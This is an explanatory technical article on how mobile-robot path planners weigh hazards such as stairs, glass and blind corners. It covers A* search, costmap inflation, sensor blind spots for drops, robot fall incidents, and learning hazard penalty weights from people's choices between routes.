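# Using Human Feedback on Unsafe Places in a Robot's Path-Planning Costs

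## How a planner chooses a route, and why the shortest one can be dangerous

A mobile robot's path planner is the software that finds a route from the robot's current position to a goal. It compares possible routes using a cost function, which gives each route a number, and picks the route with the lowest number. In the simplest case, the number is the route's length in metres, so the planner picks the shortest, or distance-optimal, route. This route can run along the open edge of a staircase or cut across a blind corner, because the cost depends only on length.

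Human feedback is one way to correct this. People judge which routes or places are unsafe by choosing between two routes, labelling a spot, correcting a movement or complaining afterwards. Software then turns their judgements into hazard penalties, which are extra amounts added to the cost of passing through a place. The penalties change the costs the planner uses, but not how it searches for the lowest-cost route. What feedback can and cannot change about a route therefore depends on how that search works.

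### From floor plan to graph

Most planners for wheeled robots work on a map divided into square cells, each marked as free or occupied. *Cost-Aware Kinematically Feasible Planning for Mobile and Surface Robotics* (Macenski, Booker and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard planner of Nav2, the navigation package of the open-source Robot Operating System (ROS). The paper's comparisons used cells 5 cm wide. At that size, a floor of 100 m by 100 m has four million cells.

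The free cells form a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). Each free cell is a node, with edges to its eight neighbours. A straight step to the next cell is 5 cm long and a diagonal one about 7 cm. If only length matters, these are the costs of the edges, but costs can also depend on other things, such as terrain. Stanford's *SAILORS Tutorial* gives an example from the strategy game *Civilization*, in which a step across plains might have a cost of 1 and a step across hills a cost of 5, while a wall has infinite cost. Robots do the same with a costmap, a grid in which each cell holds the cost of passing through it.

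Dijkstra's algorithm finds the lowest-cost route through such a graph. It gives the start a cost of zero and every other cell a provisional cost of infinity. It then repeatedly selects the unprocessed cell with the lowest cost and checks whether going through that cell gives any neighbour a lower cost than the one on record. If so, it records the new cost and the cell that the route came through. When it selects the goal, it stops and traces the recorded cells back to the start. The method relies on no step having a negative cost, which ensures that a cell's cost cannot fall after the algorithm selects it.

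Dijkstra's algorithm spreads out from the start in all directions, including directly away from the goal. A* (pronounced "A-star") spends less effort on the wrong side. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, published it in 1968, after work on an early mobile robot called Shakey. A* takes cells in order of

f = g + h

where g is the cost of the best route found so far from the start to the cell, h is an estimate of the cost still to come between the cell and the goal, and f is therefore an estimate of the whole trip through that cell. The usual choice for h is the straight-line distance to the goal. With h set to zero everywhere, A* becomes Dijkstra's algorithm. If h never exceeds the true remaining cost (the technical word is "admissible"), the route that A* returns is a cheapest one.

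### Why the shortest route grazes corners

Planned routes run close to walls and edges because of the geometry of short routes, not because either algorithm prefers them. Suppose all the obstacles on a floor are polygons. If a route bends in open space, a straight cut across the bend would be shorter. The same is true of a bend against a flat stretch of wall, because the inside of the bend is open floor. The shortest route can therefore bend only at a corner that juts into the free space, where the obstacle fills the inside of the bend. This makes the route a chain of straight lines that meet at corners, like a string pulled tight.

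LaValle (2020), in *Shortest-Path Roadmaps*, describes a planning method that exploits this. Its graph uses the obstacles' jutting corners as nodes instead of grid cells. The edges are the obstacle sides between neighbouring corners, plus straight lines that touch two mutually visible corners without cutting into an obstacle at either. The planner adds the start and the goal, connects each to every corner in view, and runs Dijkstra's algorithm to find the shortest route. LaValle calls the approach "in direct conflict with maximum clearance". If the robot must not touch anything, the problem has no solution, because for any route that keeps clear there is a shorter one that passes a little closer. LaValle therefore lets the robot touch the obstacles in the calculation, then shifts the result outward by an arbitrarily small amount. A grid planner whose costs are pure lengths produces a route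 that passes about as close to the obstacles, to within a cell.

"Sharp corner" can mean the edge of an object or a sharp or blind turn in the route. With an edge, such as a table corner or the end of a glass panel, the danger is contact, and a few extra centimetres of clearance remove most of it. At a sharp or blind turn, the danger is colliding with someone walking towards the robot from the far side. A few centimetres do little to prevent that, so the robot has to swing wide, slow down or go another way. Where a wall ends at a passage, the same corner can pose both dangers, because the shortest route bends around it and it blocks the view.

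### The price of a dangerous metre

The basic way to put danger into the cost function is to charge for it by the metre:

cost of a route = sum over its steps of (length + λ × hazard × length)

Each place has a hazard value, here 0 for harmless and 1 for dangerous. The penalty weight λ (lambda) is the number of metres of detour worth taking to avoid one metre of travel at hazard 1. The planner multiplies the penalty by the distance travelled because a fixed penalty per cell would double the total for the same stretch of floor if the cells were half as wide.

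Suppose a robot can reach its goal along a straight 10 m corridor, 3 m of which run beside an open staircase. The hazard is 1 on those 3 m and 0 everywhere else. The robot could instead go 2 m sideways into a parallel corridor, 10 m along it and 2 m back, for a total of 14 m. With hazard weighted by λ, the direct route costs 10 + 3λ and the detour costs 14.

| Penalty weight λ | Direct route past the stairs | Detour | Planner's choice |
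|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 | past the stairs |
| 1 | 13 | 14 | past the stairs |
| 4/3 | 14 | 14 | tie |
| 2 | 16 | 14 | detour |

At λ = 1, the robot still drives past the staircase despite the penalty. It switches to the detour only when λ exceeds 4/3, which is the 4 m of extra distance divided by the 3 m of exposure. This threshold depends on the building's layout, not on how dangerous the stairs are. If the detour were 20 m long, λ would have to exceed 10/3 before the robot left the direct corridor, even though the stairs would be just as steep. No finite λ keeps the robot away from the stairs in every building. That requires a hard constraint, which forbids the place outright.

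The formula that Macenski and colleagues built into Nav2's planner has the same form. A step of length d costs d × (1 + α × c / c_max), where c is the costmap value, c_max is the highest value on the map, and α is a weight that the user sets. The ratio c / c_max corresponds to the hazard and α to λ. In their tests α was 2, so a metre across the highest-cost passable floor cost as much as three metres of free floor, and the robot would go up to two metres out of its way to avoid that metre. They illustrate the effect with a map that contains a danger zone between start and goal. The planner that takes the cost into account plans a route around the zone, while a version that distinguishes only free from occupied cells plans a modestly shorter route straight through it. They measured computing time and path length, but not safety.

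### What a penalty does to the search

A* can keep the straight-line distance to the goal as its estimate h when penalties are added to path length, as long as every penalty is zero or more. Any route from a cell to the goal is at least as long as the straight line, and penalties can only increase its cost. The straight-line distance therefore never exceeds the true remaining cost, so A* still returns a lowest-cost route.

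A* has to search more cells when the route cost includes danger but h measures only distance. In the staircase example with λ = 0, every cell on the straight line has f = 10, and A* can follow that line to the goal without searching elsewhere. With λ = 2, each metre beside the stairs adds 3 to g and takes only 1 off h, so f rises from 10 to 12, 14 and then 16. On the detour, f is about 12.2 at the first turn and 14 at the goal. Before A* can settle on the detour, it must expand every cell it can reach with f below 14, including about two metres of the staircase stretch and nearly all of the parallel corridor. According to UT Austin's course slides, in general, the lower h is, the more nodes A* must expand.

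A better estimate recovers some of the lost speed. In Nav2's more advanced planners, Macenski and colleagues replace the straight-line estimate with a quick preliminary search backwards from the goal, using the same penalised costs as the main search. The estimate therefore accounts for the danger zones and remains admissible. In a warehouse of 33,600 m², their planner for car-like robots, which uses this estimate, took 290 ms on average, against 1,358 ms for a plain grid planner with a distance estimate. The two planners also differ in other ways, so the estimate may not account for the whole difference.

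Feedback can cause problems when it is added as a bonus. Suppose people like the parallel corridor, and an engineer rewards its use by halving the cost of its 10 m. The detour now costs 2 + 5 + 2 = 9, less than the direct corridor, which costs 10 without any staircase penalty. But at the first turn of the detour, A* adds the 2 m already covered to the straight-line distance to the goal, about 10.2 m, and gets f = 12.2. The direct route reaches the goal at f = 10, so A* stops there and returns the higher-cost route. A* may miss the best path when its estimate exceeds the true remaining cost, which here is only 7, as Red Blob Games, a website of programming tutorials, also warns.

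One simple repair is to multiply the straight-line distance by the lowest cost per metre anywhere on the map, here 0.5. This makes the estimate admissible again, but also lower, so the planner searches more of the map. The other is to double all costs, which turns the bonus into a penalty on everything else. A metre of the favoured corridor then costs 1 and a metre of ordinary floor costs 2. The ranking of the routes does not change, and no step costs less than its length. Neither repair helps if a bonus is so large that a step has a negative cost. If the robot can then follow a loop whose total cost is negative, every lap lowers the route's total, and no lowest-cost route exists.

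### Penalties that engineers set by hand

Long before anyone asked bystanders for their opinion, engineers were adding penalties to keep robots off the walls. The most common is the inflation layer, which surrounds every obstacle on the costmap with a band of cost that fades with distance. The ROS developers define its terms in ROS's *Inflation Costmap Plugin*. A cell that contains an obstacle has "lethal" cost. Cells so near to it that a robot centred there would certainly collide have "inscribed" cost. Beyond that distance the value falls off as

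cost = 253 × exp(−k × (distance to obstacle − inscribed radius))

where the inscribed radius is that of the largest circle that fits inside the robot's outline, and k sets how fast the cost fades. A larger k gives lower costs, which is easy to get the wrong way round. The defaults in Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters* are k = 10 and a band that ends 0.55 m from the obstacle.

These defaults are weak protection against a staircase. If a robot has an inscribed radius of 20 cm and its side passes 30 cm from an obstacle, the formula gives a cost of about 13 out of 254. With α = 2, a metre of floor at that distance counts as 1.1 m. If the map shows the staircase as an obstacle and the robot passes it at 30 cm for 3 m, the direct route costs 10.3, so the planner still chooses it over the 14 m detour. Even when the robot's side is 10 cm from the edge, a metre counts as only about 1.7 m.

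The Nav2 maintainers think most users set the inflation layer too tightly. Nav2's *Tuning Guide* recommends a larger radius and a gentler slope, so that halls and aisles have a smooth cost gradient from wall to wall and robots keep to the middle. *Asymmetric Inflation Layer Parameters* describes a variant with different settings for the left and right sides, which makes robots favour one side of a passage.

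*The One RING* (Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues, 2024) uses a much steeper penalty. It trains a neural network in simulation to steer many different robot bodies through homes, using a million example routes planned by A*. For each body, the software found every grid point where the body touched nothing, measured the distance from that point to the nearest obstacle (clipped to a limited range), and set the point's cost to one over the cube of that distance. The cost of moving between two neighbouring points was the higher of their two costs. Where the clipping does not interfere, one step at 25 cm from a table costs as much as 64 steps at 1 m, whereas Nav2's formula with α = 2 never makes a step cost more than three times its length. *The One RING* has no separate term for length, so longer routes cost more only because they have more steps.

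The trained network completed more runs without a collision than the best rival on two of three simulated robots, with 67.0% against 62.0% on a Stretch and 64.5% against 42.0% on a LoCoBot. On the third, a four-legged Unitree A1, it completed 48.5% against 49.25%. The inverse-cube routes may explain some of the improvement, but Eftekhar and colleagues also trained the network further by trial and error, and the figures do not separate the two effects. A second experiment isolated the effect of a penalty, but the penalty was on collisions rather than closeness. Trial-and-error training uses a reward function, which is like a cost function except that higher is better. When the researchers subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each collision, the collision rate fell from 7.77% to 4.03% and the share of collision-free runs rose from 46.9% to 60.6%. The success rate fell by just over one percentage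 point.

Inflation and the inverse cube treat all obstacles alike. *Semantic-Enhanced Path Planning for Safety-Centric Indoor Robots Navigation* (Omer, Torta and Monteriù, 2024) gives different materials different penalties. Its map labels walls and glass separately, and for each material the user sets two distance thresholds and three penalties: one for cells closer than the first threshold, one for cells between the two, and one for everything beyond. All the values must be zero or more. The paper also proposes a smooth alternative that uses a logarithm, with an offset to keep the logarithm defined. But a logarithm is negative when its argument is between 0 and 1, so careless settings can make the penalty negative, which favors a cell instead of penalizing it. The paper also describes A* as adding the penalty to the heuristic cost, h. Taken literally, this means that the penalty changes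 the order in which A* examines cells but isn't counted in the finished route's total cost, and A* is no longer guaranteed to find the lowest-cost route.

In tests in a simulated building with two rooms, a hallway and a glass partition, the robot kept close to the walls and away from the glass, as instructed, in most scenarios. Changing the penalty values could drastically change the route to the same goal, and poor values produced needless detours.

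*Multi-layer robotic controller for enhancing the safety of mobile robot navigation* (Omer and Monteriù, 2025) makes this planner one layer of a larger system for buildings with elderly or disabled residents. The locations of walls and glass now come from a building information model, the detailed digital record that architects keep of a building. Software stores the distance from each cell to the nearest wall and the nearest glass surface in advance, and the planner computes penalties from these distances. The evidence is again a simulation. It compares the ordinary A* route with the penalised one, which stays well clear of the glass, but gives no figures for how often or by how much the clearance improved.

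### Dangers that distance does not capture

All these penalties estimate danger from the distance to something on the map, so a staircase that the map does not show gets no penalty. It may be missing because the robot's sensors detect things that stick up from the floor. The inflation layer can even make the route more dangerous. In a corridor with a wall on the left and unmapped descending stairs on the right, cost falls with distance from the wall, so the lowest-cost path shifts towards the stairs.

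Planners handle mapped dangers only somewhat better. Inflation and the inverse cube each assign the same cost to a point thirty centimetres from a plaster wall as to a point thirty centimetres from the top step of a staircase, although a small steering error would cause a scrape at the wall and a fall at the stairs. A blind turn also gets the same cost as the straight stretch before it if the robot stays equally far from the wall. Labelling glass and walls separately helps only with those two, and somebody still has to decide in advance which materials matter and what cost to give each.

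The cost formula does not require hazard to depend on the distance to the nearest wall. Hazard can be any number attached to a place. In *Motion Planning in Environments with Dangerzones*, Sent and Overmars (2001) modelled danger zones as regions in their own right, explicitly not as margins around obstacles. Their planner ruled out positions in which the robot lay entirely inside a zone, rather than applying a penalty weight. They proved that, if zones and obstacles do not touch one another, a route still exists under this restriction whenever one existed without it. The ROS developers likewise allow users to write their own costs into a region "independent of any obstacles", and Nav2 has a filter that can mark zones as forbidden or raise or lower their cost. All of these methods need the zones as input, and the robot's own measurements may not supply them.

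Omer and Monteriù put ten holes, each 20 cm across, in the floor of a simulated corridor. The robot's sensors could not detect them, so users watched its camera view on a screen and pressed a key when a hole reached the centre of the picture. The software then placed a virtual obstacle 2 m ahead of the robot. Over 82 trials, the virtual obstacle was on average 0.25 m from the hole's true position, and in all but three the error was small enough for the robot to avoid the hole. No route may cross a virtual obstacle, so the planner cannot weigh it against a detour as it could a cost.

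## Stairs, drops, glass and other hazards that sensors miss

Besides holes in the floor, Omer and Monteriù list stairs, ramps, transparent materials, thin furniture legs and short objects as hazards that a robot's sensors can miss. The map cells that contain these hazards can look like free floor.

### Why a dangerous place can look free

Robots build their maps mostly from distance measurements. A laser scanner (lidar) sends out pulses of light and times the reflections, and the robot marks an obstacle in each map cell that a reflection came from. A depth camera measures the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Both depend on light coming back from a surface.

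Many indoor robots carry a laser scanner that sweeps a single horizontal plane, perhaps 20 or 30 cm above the floor. It detects a table's legs but misses the tabletop, anything lower than the plane, and a descending staircase. Glass is also hard to detect because most of the light passes through the pane or bounces off at an angle, so the scanner either measures the distance to something behind the glass or gets no reading. Solid objects block the scanner's view of the area behind them, so a robot approaching a blind corner has no measurements of the far side.

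The planner has to assume something about cells without measurements. If it treated them all as blocked, it could not plan a route to a goal beyond the range of its sensors. *Vision-Aided Online A\* Path Planning for Efficient and Safe Navigation* (Kumar and Sandhan, 2025) describes a planner for service robots that treats unexplored areas as free space and plans again as a depth camera reveals more of the building.

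The same system counts an object as an obstacle only if it is more than 10 cm high, so a stairwell, which drops below the floor, doesn't count. The published mapping algorithm marks a cell as occupied when a measured point falls in it, and has no step for marking cells where the floor is missing. A separate terrain analysis supports close-range driving and might catch some drops, but Kumar and Sandhan report no tests with stairs or drops.

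### The geometry of a drop

A negative obstacle, such as a ditch or a staircase going down, is also a small target for a sensor near the ground. Suppose a sensor at height H looks across level floor towards a gap of width w that begins at distance R. The line of sight to the near edge slopes down at an angle whose tangent is H/R. For the far edge, the tangent is H/(R + w). The gap fills the angle θ between these two lines, and the formula for the tangent of a difference gives

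tan θ = Hw / (H² + R(R + w))

With H = 0.3 m, w = 1 m and R = 3 m, the angle is about 1.4°. A box 0.3 m high at the same distance spans about 5.7°.

| Distance R | Angle of a 1 m gap | Angle of a 0.3 m box | Visible depth of the gap's far side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 8.2° | 16.7° | 30 cm |
| 2 m | 2.8° | 8.5° | 15 cm |
| 3 m | 1.4° | 5.7° | 10 cm |
| 6 m | 0.4° | 2.9° | 5 cm |

At long range, θ is roughly proportional to Hw/R², so doubling the distance cuts θ to about a quarter but only halves the angle of the box. At 3 m, a 3D scanner with beams 2° apart would land two or three beams on the box and might land none in the gap. Mounting the sensor higher increases θ. At a height of 1 m, the same gap at 3 m fills 4.4°.

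The last column of the table shows how little of the gap's depth a sensor can see. A line of sight that just clears the near edge drops by only wH/R before it reaches the far side. At 3 m, this is 10 cm, so the sensor cannot distinguish a trench 15 cm deep from a lift shaft.

Descending stairs are even harder to detect. If each step is 17 cm high and 28 cm deep, the staircase descends 0.61 m for every metre forward. From 3 m away, the sensor's line of sight past the top edge descends only 0.1 m per metre, so it passes over every step and ends at a far wall or on the floor below. The sensor must be within about 0.5 m of the top edge to see any treads. A robot travelling at 1 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² needs that whole distance to stop.

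Software can instead look for missing floor by checking for readings that are absent or longer than expected. But black carpet, polished tiles and puddles can also return too little light, and a low ridge can hide the floor behind it. A robot that treated every missing reading as a drop would often stop unnecessarily.

### An off-road test near water and quarries

Drops are much easier to measure from above. Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues combined aerial lidar with satellite images and OpenStreetMap data to produce a costmap that extends far beyond the range of a robot's own sensors (*Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, 2026). They collected 299 scenes covering about 1,244 km² and 1,130 km of GPS traces that drivers had uploaded to OpenStreetMap. About two thirds of the GPS distance was more than 5 m from the centre line of any mapped road or trail.

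The drivers never said what was dangerous. Their traces show only where a vehicle got through, and ground without a trace may be perfectly passable. Viswanath and colleagues therefore trained a neural network with a "positive-unlabelled" loss:

loss = π × (error from calling driven cells a route) + |Δ|

Δ = (error from calling unlabelled cells off-route) − π × (error from calling driven cells off-route)

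In the published equations, each "error" is the penalty for assigning a low probability to the stated label, and π is the estimated share of cells that belong to driven corridors. An ordinary classifier would use only the first part of Δ and learn to reject all undriven ground. The subtraction removes the part of that error that comes from usable unlabelled cells.

This loss trains an output that predicts the likely corridor between a start and a goal. A second output, which shares most of the network, scores each cell from 0 to 1 for how easily a vehicle can cross it, whatever the destination. The planner uses one minus this score as the cost. Training pulls the score towards 1 on mapped roads and trails and towards 0.75 on past traces. Three further terms come from the aerial lidar. They lower the score where the surface reflects weakly (often vegetation or water), where the slope is steep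 and where the height changes abruptly. The slope target is

exp(−s² / (2 × 0.445²))

with the slope s in radians. It equals 1 on level ground, about 0.84 at 15°, 0.5 at 30° and 0.21 at 45°.

The lidar terms helped more than the human traces to distinguish one piece of ground from another. Viswanath and colleagues compared the scores of a heavily used route and a little-used one in 73 pairs with the same endpoints. A network trained only to predict driven corridors separated the two by 0.019. Adding the targets for roads and past traces increased the gap to 0.035, adding the lidar terms instead increased it to 0.124, and including everything increased it to 0.200. Both routes in each pair were passable, so the gap measures preference rather than danger. Still, the result suggests that a network learns little from examples of safe driving about the places that drivers avoided.

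The field trials used a Clearpath Warthog, a wheeled off-road robot, at up to 2 m/s. The two test sites, on a Texas A&M campus, were not in the training data. One had a 250 m embankment beside a lake, and the other had more than 9 km² of grassland, forest, trails, lakes and quarries. On every route, a short-range planner handled obstacles that the robot's own sensors detected. This planner either followed waypoints from the long-range planner and its learned costmap or had only a simple steering rule to guide it towards the goal. A human driver's route served as the baseline.

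| Route | Human driver | With long-range planner | Short-range planner only | Interventions with long-range planner | Interventions with short-range planner only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 m | 335 m | 360 m | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 379 m | 386 m | 392 m | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 765 m | 810 m | 901 m | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 195 m | 220 m | 236 m | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 393 m | 425 m | not run | 2 | not run |
| 6 | 1,680 m | 1,714 m | not run | 3 | not run |
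| 7 | 1,680 m | 1,956 m | not run | 1 | not run |

On Route 1, the embankment hid the flat ground beyond it from the robot's sensors. Without the long-range planner, the robot climbed the embankment and came dangerously close to the water. With the planner, it went around and kept a safe distance. The dangerous route was also the longest of the three, unlike the shortcut past the staircase in the earlier example. The learned costmap gave the slopes and the water a high cost even though both looked like grass in the satellite images.

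Over the four routes that both systems drove, the long-range planner's paths were 5.5% longer in total than the human driver's, and the short-range planner's paths were 13.9% longer. Operators intervened twice with the long-range planner and 14 times with the short-range planner alone. On the other three routes, which total about 4.1 km, they intervened six times. Viswanath and colleagues report that the paths were 7.4% longer on average across all seven routes, but that figure is the mean of the routes' percentages. Comparing total lengths, as they did for the 5.5% figure, gives 8.0%.

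The costmap also kept the robot out of the quarries, which onboard sensors detect poorly. The researchers considered it too risky to send the short-range planner alone near quarry edges or on long missions, so there is no direct comparison. The field trials also don't show how much of the improvement came from learning, because the alternative had no overhead map. An offline test on 356 human drives, averaging 412 m, compared the learned costmap with one that the researchers had built by hand from overhead data and tuned for each site. They measured how far each planned route strayed from the driver's route, using the closest of four candidates. The result was 61.3 m for the learned map and 68.4 m for the hand-built one, so the learned map's advantage was fairly small.

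Viswanath and colleagues acknowledge that their costmap is overcautious where grass turns to brush and along the edges of drainage channels. They attribute this to a lack of training examples of unusual but passable ground. On Route 4, the robot sometimes went around lightly wooded areas that a human would have driven through, and its path was 13% longer than the driver's.

The map's resolution limits which drops it can show. Each cell had to contain at least 15 lidar points, and the surveys had between 5 and 27 points per square metre, which works out at cells roughly 0.7 to 1.7 m wide. Cells of that size are fine enough for a quarry but could blur a kerb or a narrow ditch. The map can also be out of date. On Route 6, the robot met an unmapped heap of sand, stopped, added a high-cost region to the map and planned a way around it. This worked because the heap stuck up where onboard sensors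 could detect it, but a newly dug hole would be harder to detect.

### Falls in public buildings

On 17 July 2017, people at Washington Harbour, an office complex in Washington, D.C., found a Knightscope K5 security robot face down in a fountain. It had gone down a set of steps, according to Kirkpatrick (2017) in *Security company is replacing a mall robot that fell into a fountain*. The building's manager said Knightscope had spent a little over a week programming the robot on site and mapping the property (Connecticut Public, 2017). After retrieving the robot's data, the manufacturer blamed the accident on a skid on a "loose brick surface". Keating (2017) wrote in *The 'suicidal robot' that drowned in a fountain didn't kill itself* that an algorithm had failed to detect the uneven ground.

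On 20 June 2024, a robot delivering documents for the city council of Gumi, South Korea, rushed towards a staircase and fell about 2 m. Witnesses quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Silently Working Then Suddenly Rushing Down Stairs* said it had been spinning in place just beforehand. The article gave the cause as undetermined, and NDTV reported that officials had suggested a navigation error, a sensor failure or a programming bug as possible causes.

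Neither Knightscope nor the officials in Gumi linked the accidents to shortest-path planning. A hazard penalty around the steps in Washington might have left the robot more room to skid, but the reports don't give the distance between its route and the steps. The Gumi robot's spinning suggests that it may no longer have been following a planned route. If so, a different cost function would not have helped.

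ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the international safety standard for personal care robots, is still in transition. It requires manufacturers to assess the risks of the particular robot and its use. No heading in its table of contents mentions stairs or drops. The headings most relevant to a fall cover robot motion, environmental conditions, localization and navigation errors, limits on where the robot may operate, and the sensing it needs for safety.

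ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a second edition, was a final draft awaiting formal approval in June 2026. It extends to robots in professional and commercial use, which appears to include security patrols and document deliveries. A draft that ISO (2024) circulated for comment has a separate clause on instability during travel and another on localization and navigation, which covers safe design, protective measures, information for users and verification.

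### How people can supply what is missing

Designers can add a sensor for a specific danger. Robot vacuum cleaners commonly have cliff sensors, which shine infrared light at the floor just ahead of the wheels. If too little light comes back, the robot stops and reverses. Cliff sensors suit slow robots. With braking at 1 m/s², a robot moving at 0.3 m/s stops in 4.5 cm, but one moving at 1 m/s needs 50 cm, so its wheels could go over the edge before it stops. Dark carpet can also trigger a false alarm. Unless the software records the drop on the map, the planner may send the robot back to the same edge.

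Users can also mark dangers themselves. Besides the key press for holes in the floor, Omer and Monteriù built virtual walls. The user activates a saved wall or enters coordinates for a new one, such as a line across a doorway. The software extends the line upwards into a sheet of points and publishes them as if a sensor had measured them, so the planner treats the wall as a real obstacle. A wall can be temporary, for example while someone cleans a room or children play there. A wall across one doorway takes 8,000 points, and Omer and Monteriù judged that a small computer such as a Raspberry Pi 4 could handle the walls for a whole home.

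A virtual wall at the top of a staircase works even if no sensor can detect the stairs, but its placement depends on the robot's estimate of its own position. If that estimate is off by 30 cm, so is the wall. Someone also has to know about the danger in advance and keep the walls up to date. Omer and Monteriù tested the walls only in simulation and reported how much computation they needed, but not how often they prevented an accident. With BLIND, a system covered below, people instead point out unseen obstacles in a motion the robot has already planned.

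Kumar and Sandhan's planner lets an operator name kinds of objects, rather than places, in a "beware list" that might include documents on an office floor, electric cables or red-marked zones. People label these items in images from the robot's camera to train a network that decides whether each pixel belongs to a listed item. The software then uses the depth reading at each selected pixel to place the item on the map, even if it is less than 10 cm high or completely flat.

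The planner then widens every obstacle by half the robot's width plus a safety margin. The test robot, a Husky, is 1.0 m long and 0.7 m wide, so half its width is 35 cm. But when the robot turns on the spot, its corners reach 61 cm from its centre, so the margin would have to be at least 26 cm to keep them clear of obstacles.

In simulation, the robot avoided mock landmines and a red zone in a forest, and a book, a cup and another red zone indoors. The real Husky drove through cluttered rooms and avoided cables, cups, bottles, a keyboard and other listed items. Reflective floors caused some image-labelling errors, but these had little effect on the runs. Kumar and Sandhan give no success rate over repeated trials and no comparison with the same planner without the list, so the results demonstrate the method but don't measure its reliability.

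Adding stairs or glass to the list might not work as well. The depth reading for a pixel in a stairwell may belong to a far wall or the floor below, so the software could put the obstacle beyond the stairs and mark the steps as free space. With glass, it could put the obstacle behind the pane. For stairs, people could instead label the strip of floor before the top step, since the camera can measure where that strip is.

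The list also doesn't record how dangerous each item is, so the planner would take the same detour to avoid a sheet of paper as to avoid a landmine.

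## Learning what a hazard should cost from choices between routes

If each hazard has its own penalty weight, a planner can take a longer detour around a landmine than around a sheet of paper. Most people can choose between two routes on a map, though few could say how many extra metres a robot should travel to avoid one metre beside an open staircase. Each choice sets a limit on the penalty weight, and a handful of choices can narrow the range enough for the planner to use.

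Nils Wilde, Dana Kulić and Stephen Smith of the University of Waterloo first applied this approach to zones that people draw on a robot's map, in a series of papers from 2018 to 2020. Other researchers had already learned drivers' preferences from the routes they chose, and robots' reward functions from comparisons between movements. The Waterloo group let people mark the areas a robot should avoid, then used their choices between routes to work out how much each area mattered.

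### What one choice reveals

In the staircase example, the direct route is 10 m long and runs beside the stairs for 3 m, so it costs 10 + 3λ. If someone prefers the 14 m detour, then

14 < 10 + 3λ, so λ > 4/3

Suppose another corridor has the same 3 m of exposure, but its only detour is 20 m long. If the same person sends the robot past the stairs, then 10 + 3λ < 20, so λ < 10/3. The most useful next question has a 17 m detour, because the two routes would cost the same at λ = 7/3, the middle of the remaining range, and either answer would halve that range. Two more well-placed questions would narrow it to a width of 0.25.

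The robot may not need that much precision. If it works only in the first corridor, the first answer is enough, because every λ above 4/3 leads to the same detour. Wilde, Kulić and Smith call a set of weights that produce the same best route an "equivalence region", and their algorithms look for the right region rather than the exact weights. But a region narrow enough for one building may be too wide for another. If a new corridor has an 18 m detour, the planner switches routes at λ = 8/3, so knowing only that λ lies between 4/3 and 10/3 isn't enough to choose the route.

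### Many zones at once

The robot in Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2018), *Learning User Preferences in Robot Motion Planning through Interaction*, carries materials around a factory. A user marks areas of avoidance, one-way roads and speed limits on a map, without saying how important each rule is. Every rule has a hidden weight in seconds:

cost of a route = travel time + w₁ × n₁ + w₂ × n₂ + …

where w₁ is the weight of the first rule and n₁ is the number of graph edges on which the route breaks it. The charge is per edge, not per metre, so the weights depend on the size of the grid cells.

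The algorithm starts with weights so high that the planner obeys every rule. It then looks for weights that fit all the answers so far but lead to a different route. It shows the user this route next to the best one so far, with the time saved and the rules broken. The user's answer gives an inequality like the ones above, which rules out some of the remaining weights. The algorithm stops when all the remaining weights lead to the same route. Until then, the robot can drive the best route so far.

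A small example from the paper has two avoidance zones, A and B, with weights a and b. One route takes 4 units of time and crosses both zones, another takes 6 and crosses only A, and a third takes 8 and crosses neither. The user first prefers the 4-unit route to the 8-unit route, so a + b ≤ 4. The user then prefers the 6-unit route to the 4-unit route, so b ≥ 2. Together, these answers imply that a ≤ 2, so the 6-unit route has a cost of at most 8 and is at least as good as the 8-unit route, even though the user never compared those two.

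Feedback can lower a penalty as well as raise it. In one of the factory maps, the route that obeyed every rule took 62 s. After learning the user's preferences, the planner chose a 46 s route that crossed an area of avoidance the user had drawn. Accepting that route means that the user would accept a delay of at most 16 s on this trip to keep the robot out of the area.

That trade is reasonable for an area that is only inconvenient, but not for one that contains an open stairwell. Wilde and colleagues intend it only for rules that are not mandatory for safety. However, their formula gives every rule a finite weight, so someone would have to remove the stairwell from the learning process and make it a hard constraint. This is more pressing with the method for choosing questions that worked better in their tests, because it always tries the lowest weights that fit the answers so far. Its first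 alternative is therefore the fastest route with every avoidance zone ignored.

The researchers proved that the algorithm finds the route the user prefers if the user's answers are consistent, because there are finitely many routes and each answer rules some out. In the worst case, the number of questions could grow exponentially with the size of the map. In simulations on the layouts of real industrial facilities, the algorithm usually took 4 to 12 questions. The simulated users had 4 to 20 rules, and the number of questions grew more slowly than the number of rules.

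The benefit of learning depended on how strongly the simulated users felt about their rules. For a cautious user who drew 20 rules but cared little about many of them, the route that obeyed every rule had a cost over 80% higher than that of the best route. A user with four rules, all important, seldom accepted any violation, so the first route was usually already the best. With random weights, learning improved on the first route in 57.4% of trials.

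### What happened with real people

Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2019) tested the approach with human participants in *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*. In sessions of about an hour, participants drew traffic rules on a map adapted from a real industrial facility, with pedestrian areas, loading docks, storage and an assembly line. They then answered up to 20 questions about a simulated robot's routes.

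This version covers many trips at once. An answer about one trip also limits the weights for the others, because the same rules apply to all of them. For each question, the software picks the trip on which the alternative route would save the most time. It also allows bonuses for using marked roads, but keeps each bonus smaller than the travel time of the shortest edge on that road so that no edge can have a negative cost.

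Nearly all participants accepted at least some alternatives, and the robot's performance, measured by travel time, improved by 14% on average. The improvement was largest for participants whose original rules had slowed the robot most, and participants' rules became more alike. The study doesn't show whether the areas people agreed to cross were dangerous. The software also favoured questions in which breaking a rule would save the most time. People who are repeatedly shown faster routes may give up more protection than they would if the questions also showed what could go wrong.

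More recent work has moved from simulated robots to physical ones. *CRED* (2026) studied how to choose informative comparisons. Its 25 participants, aged 20 to 39, compared pairs of robot trajectories in a navigation task and a tabletop task, answering six questions for each. The researchers then ran the learned reward functions on real robots. The navigation routes could cross grass, which participants knew might use more energy, so the trade-off was again between convenience and efficiency and did not involve a risk of falling.

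The researchers also asked participants about their workload and how easy the comparisons were. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) criticises earlier work on learning from rankings for focusing on final accuracy rather than the experience of teaching the robot. Waiting is part of that experience, and in the 2018 simulations, finding each new set of weights took 22 to 54 s on average, which would add up to 7 to 18 minutes over 20 questions.

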